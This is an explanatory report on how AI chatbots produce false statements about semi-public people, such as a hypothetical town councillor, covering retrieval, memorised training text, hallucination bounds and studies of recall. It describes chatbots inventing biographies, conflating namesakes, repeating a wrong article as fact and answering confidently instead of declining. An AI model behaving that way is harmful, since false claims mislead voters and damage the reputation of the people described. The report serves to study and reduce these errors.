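# How AI models misdescribe people with few web mentions, and what reduces the harm

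## Who is at risk, and how does a chatbot come to describe them?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions about named people, and so do search engines that place an AI-written answer above their links. Many of these people appear on only a few web pages. Take a hypothetical town councillor whose name appears on five: the council's list of members, an election result, a charity's list of trustees, a newspaper report of a vote on selling a playing field, and a second newspaper article, about the charity. In that last article, the reporter wrongly wrote that she had resigned as a trustee over missing money. The treasurer had resigned and she had stayed on, but the newspaper never ran a correction. A resident deciding how to vote then asks a chatbot who she is.

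Plenty of people use chatbots this way. About half of US adults report using them, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The user need not even start with a name. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, put 120 questions of the "best real estate agent in Warsaw" type to four models with web search, five times each, and at least 25.8% of the responses named an individual. For real estate agents the figure was 35.4%, for insurance brokers 9.1%. (Żatuchin works for Rankfor.AI, a firm with a commercial interest in who gets mentioned by AI.)

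### Between the celebrity and the unknown

The councillor is a semi-public person, someone whose name appears online but whose public record is too small to outweigh an error. Local politicians, doctors, reporters, musicians and small-business owners are often in this position. If a newspaper gets a film star's charity work wrong, there are thousands of other pages about the star, and some of them will include the denial. The councillor has only four other pages, and none of them confirms or denies a resignation.

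Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, measured how much less models know about people who are not famous. They gave 36 models a person's name with a short description of their role and field, asked what the model could say about them, and invited the answer "unknown". A response passed only if it contained a specific, correct fact that was not in the question. Nearly every model passed for winners of the Nobel, Turing and Fields prizes. The average pass rate was 40% for working researchers, 12% for gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and 2% or less for invented people. The score counts declining to answer and answering wrongly both as zero, although they are very different outcomes for the person described.

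*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, a paper on data protection law, goes further, claiming that GPT "probably" knows you if a website carried your information. Li and Shi's figures suggest that this is an overstatement, at least if knowing someone means producing a true fact about them on request.

If someone has no web presence, no bad article can mislead a chatbot about them, but it may still guess. For *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) tested eight models on 100 famous people and 100 made-up names, wording each question several ways to see whether the answers converged on one value. Answers converged much more for the famous people. The models also converged on some wrong values, and many repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness. In a separate test on ordinary EU residents, GPT-4o got 11 of 50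 attributes right at least 60% of the time, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken, some of which can be guessed from a name alone.

The councillor is arguably worse off than the unknown person, because a chatbot can get her town, party and office right. A reader who recognises those details has some reason to believe the next sentence, even if it is false.

### How an answer about a person comes together

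In pretraining, the first stage, a developer gathers a very large collection of documents, much of it from public web pages, and trains a model to predict the next word in them. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* says the resulting model contains no copies of the documents, only weights that reflect patterns in them. That is a fair description of what the model contains, but Staufer (2025) points out in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that models can still reproduce training passages verbatim or in paraphrase.

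Parametric memory is what a model can state from its trained weights, without looking anything up. *Memory in Large Language Models (2025)* describes how researchers probe it with fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "Dante was born in ...". Staufer treats the contents as statistical associations between a person, a property and a value, for example this councillor, "trustee of", that charity. These associations don't include web addresses, so a chatbot that answers from memory has no link to the article behind a claim, and neither the resident nor the councillor can check it. Staufer adds that models often group together people who seldom appear in the training text, which limits how much unique detail a model can reconstruct about any one of them. This grouping may also make a model more likely to attribute one person's facts to another.

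Developers do try to keep some personal information out of training data. According to OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025), the company excludes sites that aggregate personal data, removes duplicates, and runs a tool that masks personal details before training. OpenAI says the tool can tell, for example, a famous scientist's biography from a private individual's contact details. The councillor falls somewhere between the two, but a news story about missing charity money looks much more like biography than like a phone number, so the tool would probably leave it in.

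A model that has only been pretrained continues text and makes a poor assistant. Developers later use human feedback on its answers to train it to respond helpfully to questions, a stage called post-training. OpenAI also uses this stage to train its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, even when that information is online. But a question about an elected official's record is hardly a request for private information, and training a model to protect privacy does not ensure that its answers are true.

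The chatbot's other source is retrieval, which means fetching web pages when a question is asked and writing the answer from them. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot may search automatically when a question "would benefit from current information", and users can also turn search on themselves. ChatGPT typically rewrites the question as one or more targeted queries, sends them to search providers, and may send narrower ones after the first results arrive. The user's approximate location and saved memories can affect those queries. For the councillor, the query might be her name and the town's, and the results might include all five pages or only two. OpenAI warns that the results can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

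### Why the same question gets different answers

Two people can ask ChatGPT the same question about the councillor and get answers drawn from different sources. One uses it at home with search on. The other uses it at work, where the employer has disabled search, so ChatGPT will not search even if asked, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*. A third arrangement, described in OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, uses OpenAI's stored copies of web pages instead of the live web. If the newspaper corrected its article, users of that version could keep getting the old text until OpenAI refreshed its copy.

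Even specialists can fail to notice when a chatbot answers from its training instead of searching the web. Żatuchin sent the first 600 OpenAI queries through a programming interface that did not support web search for the GPT-5 family. The answers looked normal but rested on training alone, so Żatuchin had to collect them all again. In the second round, 137 of the 600 responses still had no citation, but by the paper's counts 136 of those were questions back to the user, such as which Dublin the user meant. Gemini's 31 uncited responses out of 600 are more likely to be answers from memory.

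Memory also matters when search is on. Li and Shi describe it as setting the default, meaning what the model outputs before any tool runs. When a page contradicts a memorised fact, it is hard to predict which one the model will use. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models statements that contradicted what they had learned, such as false claims about capital cities. Larger models tended to rely on memory, and models generally relied on it more for frequently mentioned subjects, though the effect of frequency disappeared in two of the larger models tested. Rewording the question could change reliance on memory by as much as 80 percentage points. Capital cities are very different subjects from councillors, but if the general tendency carries over, a model describing a person with few mentions should usually follow the page over its memory, whether or not the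 page is accurate.

### Four routes to a false statement

A false statement about the councillor can come about by invention, conflation, repetition of a wrong source, or misreading of a correct one:

- Invention: no page covers her life before politics, and the chatbot supplies a failed business and a bankruptcy.
- Conflation: a woman of the same name in another county has a fraud conviction, and the chatbot attaches it to the councillor.
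- Repetition: the chatbot finds the faulty newspaper article and answers that she resigned from the charity over missing money.
- Misreading: the newspaper correctly reported that she voted against selling the playing field, and the chatbot answers that she voted to sell it.

A hallucination is any plausible but false statement that a model produces, though most people use the term to mean invention. Staufer and Morehouse's results suggest that details like net worth and step-parents are most at risk. Even for famous people, the models' precision on such details was often below 20%, while their measured confidence stayed moderate. These details are missing far more often when a person's record is only five pages.

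Conflation means attaching facts about one person to another, or giving a person the wrong role in a true story. It is hard to catch because each fact may be accurate, a point that *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) makes for the search-marketing trade. A mild version happened to Honieh Barzegari, a physician who ran in British Columbia's provincial election in October 2026. *Candidate warns voters not to rely on AI for election info* (Jäger, 2026) reports that when voters asked ChatGPT about the candidates in Barzegari's district, it showed pictures of other women. For another candidate, it showed a picture of her party leader. Grok, Claude and Gemini answered the same question accurately. Barzegari insisted that a shortage of pictures could not explain the error, since the party's website and many other pages carried the right one. If so, a thin record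 only partly explains conflation, and adding more correct pages will not always fix it.

Repetition happens when a system takes a wrong source at face value. *New sources of inaccuracy?* recounts how, in February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. *SearchAuditor (2026)*, a study of failures in AI search agents, describes a case closer to the councillor's. An agent had to identify a person from three biographical clues. It found a snippet from a crossword-help site about the last name of a South Sudanese economist, treated it as conclusive, and answered with an economist's surname. The study classifies this as "unverified source reliance".

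A remedy for one kind of error may do nothing for another. If the councillor persuades the newspaper to correct its article, that should make chatbots less likely to repeat the error, at least those that fetch the live page, but it won't remove the bankruptcy claim, which was never on any page. Turning on web search might remove that claim by giving the chatbot real sources, but it also brings in the faulty article. Training a model to say "I don't know" when it has learned little about someone doesn't help much if a retrieved page states the falsehood outright. Directing a chatbot to the right source can also fail, as when Barzegari told ChatGPT to take the picture from the party's website.

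### The claim to be tested

The councillor's case suggests that a single erroneous article can dominate what a model says about a semi-public person. The article could do this through parametric memory, if it was in the training text and influenced the model's parameters, or through retrieval, if a search returns it when someone asks about the person.

There is a reason to take the retrieval version seriously. Search engine researchers call a topic a "data void" when good sources are so scarce that whatever does exist rises to the top. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to chatbots with web search. The researchers gave four chatbots 13 prompts based on Kremlin disinformation and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claims, and 8% linked to the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked sites. Those links almost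 always appeared when the prompt concerned a narrow detail that mainstream outlets had not covered. This partly fits the claim about the councillor, but the study is small, it covers propaganda rather than people, and the researchers call the mechanism tentative. Most of the answers that cited those sites also did not endorse the false story, so a link to a bad source does not show that the source determined the answer.

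The size of the void also depends on what the resident asks. If the resident asks who the councillor is, the faulty article is one of five relevant pages, and a chatbot could reasonably leave out the resignation or mention that only one newspaper reported it. If the resident asks whether she has ever been involved in a scandal, the faulty article is the only relevant page.

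## How much does a model remember about a rarely mentioned person?

A chatbot that answers without searching can repeat the faulty article about the councillor only if training left some trace of that article in the model's weights. Whether a trace survives depends heavily on the number of exposures, which is how many times a fact appears in the training text. The story of her resignation has had at most one. Researchers call a fact that appears exactly once a singleton, and a theorem links the share of singletons in the training text to how often a model invents answers.

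### Counting the documents behind an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers to trivia questions with the models' training text. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the main entity in the question and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", that meant every document containing both Dante and Florence. They found these documents by running name-tagging software over 2.1 terabytes of text.

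The number of relevant documents is only a rough measure of how often a fact appears. The researchers took 300 questions and read one document counted as relevant to each. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something useful, and the remaining 40% were no help. So a fact with ten documents counted as relevant might appear in only three or four of them.

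Accuracy still rose clearly with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters (weights), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

Rare facts don't seem to make for harder questions. People who answered with the background text in front of them did best on the questions with few relevant documents, though they also had shorter pages to read for those. A retraining test gives more convincing evidence that accuracy depends on relevant documents in the training data. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained it again from scratch without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had started with many relevant documents but barely changed on those that had started with few, because the original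 model had mostly got them wrong anyway.

When the question's entity and the answer appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents mentioning just one of them no longer predicted accuracy. The total number of pages about the councillor, five, is therefore a poor guide to what a model will recall about her. Her party might appear on three of those pages, but the playing-field vote appears on only one.

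A larger collection of training text may not help a rarely mentioned person much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five differently built collections and found that facts rare in one were usually rare in the others. They also estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions about rare facts. They got that figure by extending a straight line far beyond the models they tested, all now several years old, so it deserves little weight.

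### How many exposures does a fact need?

Most of the trivia questions concerned facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, which is a long way from a local politician with five pages. To study rarer facts, a researcher can make people up and decide exactly how often each one appears. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, did this in November 2026. Their main question was whether training with cheaper, less precise arithmetic makes models worse at learning rare facts, but the experiment also measures how many exposures a fact needs. The version on web text went as follows:

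1. They invented 20,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and city of work.
2. They split the people evenly into nine groups, to appear 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 times.
3. For every appearance they generated a new short biography, with the six facts in random order and one of five wordings for each.
4. They scattered the biographies among ordinary web pages, so that biographies made up about 7% of the text, and trained small models on the mixture.
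5. They gave each trained model the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "was born in", and checked whether its top prediction was the start of the right answer.

The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% at about 10 exposures to 80% at about 100. Based on these results, a model would remember almost nothing about the councillor, whether true or false.

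But these models were tiny, with 42.5 million parameters, about 4,000 times fewer than BLOOM. The number of exposures needed also depends on what else is in the training text. When Lu and Zhang trained the same design on biographies alone, it could pick out the right value for 83% of facts that had appeared 4 to 16 times. The vocabulary and the length of training also changed, so the web pages may not account for the whole difference. The test was also fairly easy because the prompts reused wording from the training biographies, whereas a resident who asks a chatbot about the councillor will phrase the question differently from the newspaper.

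Models trained on web text with the cheaper arithmetic needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. Their average error in predicting held-out text, the usual measure of training quality, rose only 2%. Frequent material dominates that average, so a developer could save money this way and see almost no change in the average, even though the model recalls fewer obscure people. The 1.5 ratio may not hold for commercial models, which are far larger and train on far more text.

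In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a larger model, OLMo-7B, on 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. The model has 7 billion parameters, and its training text is public. The chance of a correct answer rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of documents (a correlation of 0.93), so going from 10 documents to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

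They also looked for the document count that best separated recalled facts from forgotten ones, and in English it was 108. This is weak evidence for a threshold near the top of Lu and Zhang's range, despite the close match. The cut-off sorted 82% of the English facts correctly, but the model recalled roughly 80% of them, so guessing "recalled" every time would have done nearly as well. The published figures also imply that no more than a few dozen English facts fell below the cut-off. And because the study tested facts like the capital of France, its results can't establish how many mentions a model needs to remember facts about a councillor.

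The number of exposures can also differ from the number of web pages. If forty sites republish a false story word for word, a developer that removes duplicates, as OpenAI says it does, may reduce them to one exposure. But all forty versions may stay in the training data if forty reporters each rewrite the story. It helps the councillor that only one newspaper ran the false story about her.

### Two or three exposures can be enough, for a while

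*Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023) reports very different numbers. Orhan took 19 pretrained models, with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters, and trained them further on 600 sentences from recent blog posts, showing each sentence one, two or three times. Orhan then gave each model the first half of a sentence and compared its continuation with the real second half. After one exposure, no model came close to perfect recall. After two, the best models did very well, and after three, most were nearly perfect.

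Timing probably explains most of the gap between three exposures and several dozen. Orhan tested the models right after training them on the sentences. When Orhan then trained one of them, GPT-J-6B, on sentences from news articles, recall of the blog sentences dropped steeply within about ten weight updates and then declined slowly. Lu and Zhang spread each person's biographies across the whole of training, so other text had plenty of time to overwrite what the model had learned.

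The tasks differed too. Orhan's models were given half a sentence, which is a much stronger cue than a person's name, and they only had to continue text they had seen word for word. Orhan also searched for the training settings that gave the best memory. Model size may account for some of the gap, but long pretraining does not seem to, because a version of GPT-J-6B that Orhan trained from scratch on a tiny fraction of the usual text did about as well.

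However, GPT-J-6B could still reproduce some of the sentences almost perfectly even after 100,000 further updates. A model will probably forget a sentence that appeared three times in its training data, but it may not.

### Recognising is easier than recalling

Orhan also tested recognition, which requires only that a model respond differently to something it has seen before. After a single exposure to a sentence in training, almost all the models assigned it a higher probability than a new sentence nearly every time, even when the two differed by a single synonym. Recognition also persisted through further training much better than recall did.

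So a model may retain enough of a sentence to favour it over a similar one, but not enough to produce it. A model that would never bring up the councillor's resignation by itself might still agree if a user asked, "Didn't she resign over missing money?" Orhan didn't test leading questions, so this is a guess.

The order of the names in a yes-or-no question affects whether a model recognises a fact. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of siblings, spouses, twin towns and neighbouring places. OLMo2-13B agreed that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but did not agree that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego. In general, when one name was common in the training text and the other rare, models confirmed the fact more often if the common name came first. Someone asking about a semi-public person will usually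 start with that person's name, which is the harder order for models.

How much a model remembers about a person is a separate question from whether it says false things about them. A model can recognise a name, recall nothing about the person, and still write several paragraphs about them. It can also recall a true fact and surround it with invented ones. A single score for "how much the model knows" can hide these differences, so it helps to check what each study counts as success.

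### What models recall about real people

Li and Shi found that models recall little about people who are not famous. They tested 36 models on 4,685 people and things in 54 groups, including medallists, academics, actors, software projects and research papers. The models answered from memory, and the score for each person or thing, called NameRank, is the share of models that passed. A NameRank of 0.12 means that about four of the 36 did. Li and Shi call a pass "recognition", but a model had to give a specific true fact to pass, so the score measures recall.

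Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers against a reference profile of each person or thing. It could use anything in its memory to reject a claim, but it could credit only facts it could verify. Li and Shi also ran invented people through the same process to find out how often the grader would accept a lucky guess. The scores below are group averages, as percentages.

| Group | Models that recalled a true fact |
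|---|---|
| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000–2023 | 98% |
| Originators of a named technical method | 65% |
| Computer science faculty | 55% |
| Authors of award-winning papers | 53% |
| Working researchers | 40% |
| Putnam Fellows (top scorers in a North American university mathematics contest) | 34% |
| Gold medallists, International Mathematical Olympiad | 12% |
| Listed authors of the DeepSeek-V3 report | 10% |
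| Listed authors of the GPT-5 system card | 9% |
| Chinese mathematics and physics olympiad medallists | 3% |
| Invented people | 2% or less |

The order of the groups is more reliable than the percentages. When Li and Shi had GPT-5.1 mark a sample of the same answers, the figure fell from 42% to 18% for working researchers and from 12% to 3% for International Mathematical Olympiad medallists, but the order of the groups did not change. Users may also leave out the role and field that Li and Shi included in their question.

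Of these groups, the closest to town councillors may be the 103 medallists of a 2009 Chinese informatics contest for school students, because Li and Shi tested everyone on the official list, not only those with a noticeable web profile. None of the 36 models recalled anything about 28 of the 49 bronze medallists. For a typical gold medallist, about two models recalled something.

### Named works count for more than credentials

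Li and Shi attribute this order to web text attaching facts to distinctive names, which benefits people whose own names often appear beside one. When a method has a memorable name, every tutorial and follow-up paper repeats it, and some also mention the inventor. An olympiad medal is a great achievement, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to keep writing about the medallist.

A person's work is often better known than the person, and it scored higher in seven of ten such pairs. For example, the software library Tianshou scored 0.78, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. Li and Shi also added the name of the work to the question about its creator. On average this made no difference, so users probably can't get much more information about a person by mentioning what they made.

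The listed authors are a useful test of whether a bare mention helps a model remember someone, because their names appear in documents about very famous AI systems, but inside long lists of contributors. Li and Shi compared models whose training data ended before the GPT-5 system card came out with models whose data ended later. The earlier models recalled a true fact about the card's authors 5% of the time, and the later ones 4%. For the DeepSeek-V3 authors, the rate rose from 1% to 12%, but it rose by much more among people whose web presence had not suddenly changed, because newer models are better at recalling facts about people. Being on a list therefore seems to have added nothing. Three of the councillor's five pages are much like lists, so they may not help either.

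The improvement in newer models is also uneven. For each additional year of training data, the score rose by about 0.24 for working researchers, by 0.07 for International Mathematical Olympiad medallists, and by 0.02 for the GPT-5 authors. These figures come from comparing different models, large and small, so they mix several kinds of progress. Still, they suggest that scores are rising much faster for people with a moderate public record than for people with almost none.

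Fame and merit explain only part of the rest. Among working researchers, citation counts accounted for about a fifth of the variation in NameRank. Computer science faculty in the United States averaged 0.64 and those in China 0.33, though the Chinese sample had only eight people. Li and Shi attribute this gap mainly to how much English text there is about a person's work. Among computer science faculty, people with typically male first names scored 0.085 higher than people with typically female ones.

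They also tested 258 news events from 2021 to 2023, using Wikipedia page views to measure public attention. The peak in views predicted recall much better than how long the attention lasted. If the same is true of people, a model could recall more from one week of heavy coverage than from twenty years of routine council business. That would harm anyone whose only heavy coverage was about an accusation, even if other pages contradicted it.

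### Models that refuse and models that always answer

Models can behave very differently when NameRank is low. Li and Shi found one cluster of models that often replied "unknown" when they had no information to give, and another that always produced a confident biography. They do not name the models in either cluster or report how many models each contained. They do report that the few passes for invented people came mainly from smaller open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), while the leading models almost always declined or gave nothing specific.

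About a third of the roughly 128,000 answers that were not refusals contained no fact that earned credit. Not all of these were false, since some were vague or only restated the question, but they include what Li and Shi describe as fabricated biographies of little-known researchers with common names.

The leading models can often tell which names they can describe. Li and Shi showed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs of names and asked which one they knew more about. When a pair contained an invented name and one the model could describe, the models chose the invented name once in 684 tries. They did worse when a real but obscure name replaced the invented one, choosing correctly between 63% and 74% of the time and wrongly between 9% and 14%. In the remaining cases, they mostly declined to choose.

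Li and Shi invited models to answer "unknown", which people rarely do when they use a chatbot. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) studied what models write when simply asked for a description. Their dataset, RiDiC, contains 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, sorted into popular, middling and rare by Wikipedia page views. They had three models write about each one, split the answers into individual claims, and used another model to check every claim against Wikipedia.

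GPT-5 did best, but it still did much worse on rare subjects than on popular ones. In English, Wikipedia supported 74% to 88% of its claims about popular subjects, depending on the category, and 50% to 63% of its claims about rare ones. For Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, the ranges were 53% to 72% for popular subjects and 25% to 43% for rare ones. These figures overstate the errors somewhat, because a claim can be true without appearing on the Wikipedia page. However, adding search results and linked pages to the evidence did not close the gap between popular and rare subjects. In a direct check of river lengths, Llama-3-8B was off by an average of 7% for popular rivers and 63% for rare ones.

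RiDiC contains no people, and current models may do better than GPT-5, which dates from 2025. But RiDiC leaves out anything with only a stub of a Wikipedia article, and its "rare" group includes the River Yare in England and the Renault Avantime, which are better documented than almost any councillor.

The length of the answers is at least as worrying as their accuracy. GPT-5 had less reliable information about rare subjects but wrote nearly as much about them. It made about 30 claims about a popular river and 27 about a rare one, and the number hardly changed for disasters and cars. The councillor's five pages may not contain 27 facts about her, and a model answering from memory has probably retained few of the facts they do contain.

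## Why does a model invent details about someone it barely knows?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and the wrong year.

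Nothing else about Kalai reveals the date, so a model that has not memorised it can only guess or decline. A statistical argument explains why pretraining produces models that guess. Studies of models' internal activity help explain why chatbots still guess about some names, even though developers train them not to.

### Estimating what the training text left out

The statistical argument starts from a problem about unseen cases. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were each the only one of their species. Alan Turing's method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, puts the chance that the next bird will be a species not yet on the list at about 20%. If the birdwatcher crosses out one of the 100 records at random, there is a 20% chance that its species disappears from the list, and the next bird is in much the same position as the one crossed out.

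Birthdays in training text work the same way. If a fifth of the birthday statements are about people whose birthdays the text gives only once, then about a fifth of new birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. If the model guesses those birthdays, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

A model could avoid these errors by never giving a birthday it had not seen. Pretraining discourages this because it pushes models towards calibration, where their probabilities match how often things happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) call a model calibrated if the claims it generates with a given probability appear in ordinary text about that often, on average. Ordinary text keeps mentioning the birthdays of new people, so a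 calibrated model does too, and it has to make them up.

### The bound in symbols

Kalai and Vempala proved that, for at least 99% of possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ s − miscalibration − 300 × (F / H) − 7/√n

Here s is the singleton rate, n is the number of training documents (each with at most one fact), F is the number of true facts and H is the number of possible false ones. When there are many training documents and H is much larger than F, the last two terms are tiny, so the hallucination rate is at least about the singleton rate minus the miscalibration.

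This result covered models that generate text without a question to answer. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions, and to "I don't know" as an answer. They began with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can do this if it counts an answer as valid whenever it gives that answer more than a certain probability. They proved that a calibrated model's error rate when writing answers is at least about twice its error rate on the easier task. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model can't judge answers it has never seen, and the bound becomes

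error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of singletons divided by N. W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model gives answers it classifies as valid and how often those answers occur in the source of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining. If it were large, making all of those answers slightly more or less likely would improve the model's predictions, and training would already have made that change.

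They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about s. For facts of this kind, the singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

### A worked example

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday is stated only once. The share of such statements, called the singleton rate, is 20%, so a calibrated base model (a base model is one that has had no post-training) should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

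With only 1,000 statements, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the term containing N is 2.4, which makes the lower bound on the error rate negative. With 100 million statements and the same share of singletons, that term falls to 0.015, and 2/W is about 0.005. A perfectly calibrated model would then be wrong at least 18% of the time.

The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If 200 people's birthdays appear once each and 800 people's appear ten times each, 20% of the people have a birthday that appears once, but the singleton rate is only 2.4% (200 of 8,200 statements). The theorem weights questions the same way, since it assumes that users ask about each person as often as that person appears in the training examples. The councillor's birthday therefore hardly counts compared with Einstein's. A model with a low overall error rate could still be wrong almost every time someone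 asks about a person like her.

The bound also doesn't imply that a model will get the singletons themselves wrong. It would hold even for a model that memorised everything it saw once, because the unavoidable errors are about facts that never appeared, such as the councillor's birthday, which is on none of her five pages. Kalai and Vempala add that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent the kinds of facts that tend to appear several times, such as the titles of published articles. Limited capacity may be one reason models still invent them. Lu and Zhang's small models rarely learned facts that had appeared eight times or fewer, so real models can make many more errors than the bound's minimum.

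### Changing the share of singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether false output rises with the singleton rate. They first used bigram models, simple language models that choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training set had 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often records repeated. As the rate increased, the share of false records in the models' output rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows this share to stay below the singleton rate because miscalibration rose too.

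They then fine-tuned (trained further) four language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on synthetic biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. Again, the models made fewer false statements when there were fewer singletons. This is closer to the councillor's case, but the models are old and very small, and they learned the biographies during fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

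Miao and Kearns also reduced false output without changing the singleton rate. They repeated 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training, and T5-small's hallucination rate fell by about 40%. They attribute the drop to the repeats making the model overconfident about some people, so that it writes more about them and less about people it is less certain about.

Repetition would do little for someone outside the repeated 5%. When Miao and Kearns gave the model a person's name and asked for a detail, as the resident does, the error rate stayed roughly where it had been before the repeats. Without the repeats, it kept falling slowly. In the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition made hallucination worse, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns conclude that developers should not always remove duplicates from training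 text, but the case for that looks weaker when the aim is to protect people with few mentions.

### Does poor calibration offer a way out?

The bound subtracts miscalibration, so a badly calibrated model could have a low error rate. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that poor calibration is not enough for a low error rate unless the model also stops producing new statements. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it assigns to statements outside its training data. They assume the training data is true, so a model can't produce a falsehood without innovating. They prove that a model that innovates will almost certainly produce falsehoods.

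Let U be the number of possible statements that the model has not seen, and let K be the most statements that can be true. If the model can't tell which unseen statements are true, each one has at most a K/U chance of being true. When K is much smaller than U, a model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements puts nearly all of it on false ones, and a model that concentrates on a single unseen statement is almost always wrong. For example, if one unseen statement in 365 is true and the model gives 10% of its probability to unseen statements, then on average about 9.97% goes to false ones. More training data doesn't help if the model still gives the same share of its probability to unseen statements.

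The argument is weakest where it assumes that the model can't tell which unseen statements are more likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays, but many unseen statements about a person can be safely inferred. If the newspaper reports that the councillor voted on selling the playing field, she must have been in office that day, even if no page states it.

### What the bound leaves out

Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on how often models hallucinate applies only to calibrated models, which in practice are mostly base models. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, because a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Post-training tends to make models less calibrated. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before post-training and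 less well after it. Kalai and colleagues attribute the hallucinations that remain in chatbots largely to tests that reward guessing.

The bound also counts every false statement equally, whether it is a wrong birthday or a false fraud conviction, so it can't be used to predict how often a model will accuse someone of a crime. It gives no information about yes-or-no questions. "Did she resign over missing money?" has only one wrong answer, so 2/W is 2 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions, which depends on how well a model can tell right answers from wrong ones and doesn't involve singletons.

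Finally, the proofs assume that the training text contains no errors. If the false story about the councillor's resignation is in the training text, a model that repeats it makes no error under this assumption. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real training text contains many errors and expect them to raise the error rate, but their bound doesn't measure by how much.

### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

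Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside Google's Gemma 2 models for a signal that separates names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. They worked in four steps:

1. They asked the models for details about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two details right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong.
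2. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate components called directions, to see which directions were active as the model read each name.
3. They picked out directions that were active almost only for known names, or almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories.
4. They artificially strengthened these directions while the chat version of the model answered questions, a technique called steering.

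In the smaller Gemma 2 model, "Michael Jordan" activated the main "known" direction, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the main "unknown" one. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" direction, the model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" direction made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to describe, but reduced refusals only slightly across the 100 questions. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

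Ferrando and colleagues found these directions using the base model, but steering the chat model with them changed how often it refused. This suggests that during pretraining a model learns to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and that post-training then links this distinction to refusal.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a circuit makes the model reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question is about Michael Jordan, a feature (an internal pattern) for familiar names suppresses that default, and Claude answers. The default stays on for Michael Batkin, an unknown name, so Claude declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude quite consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

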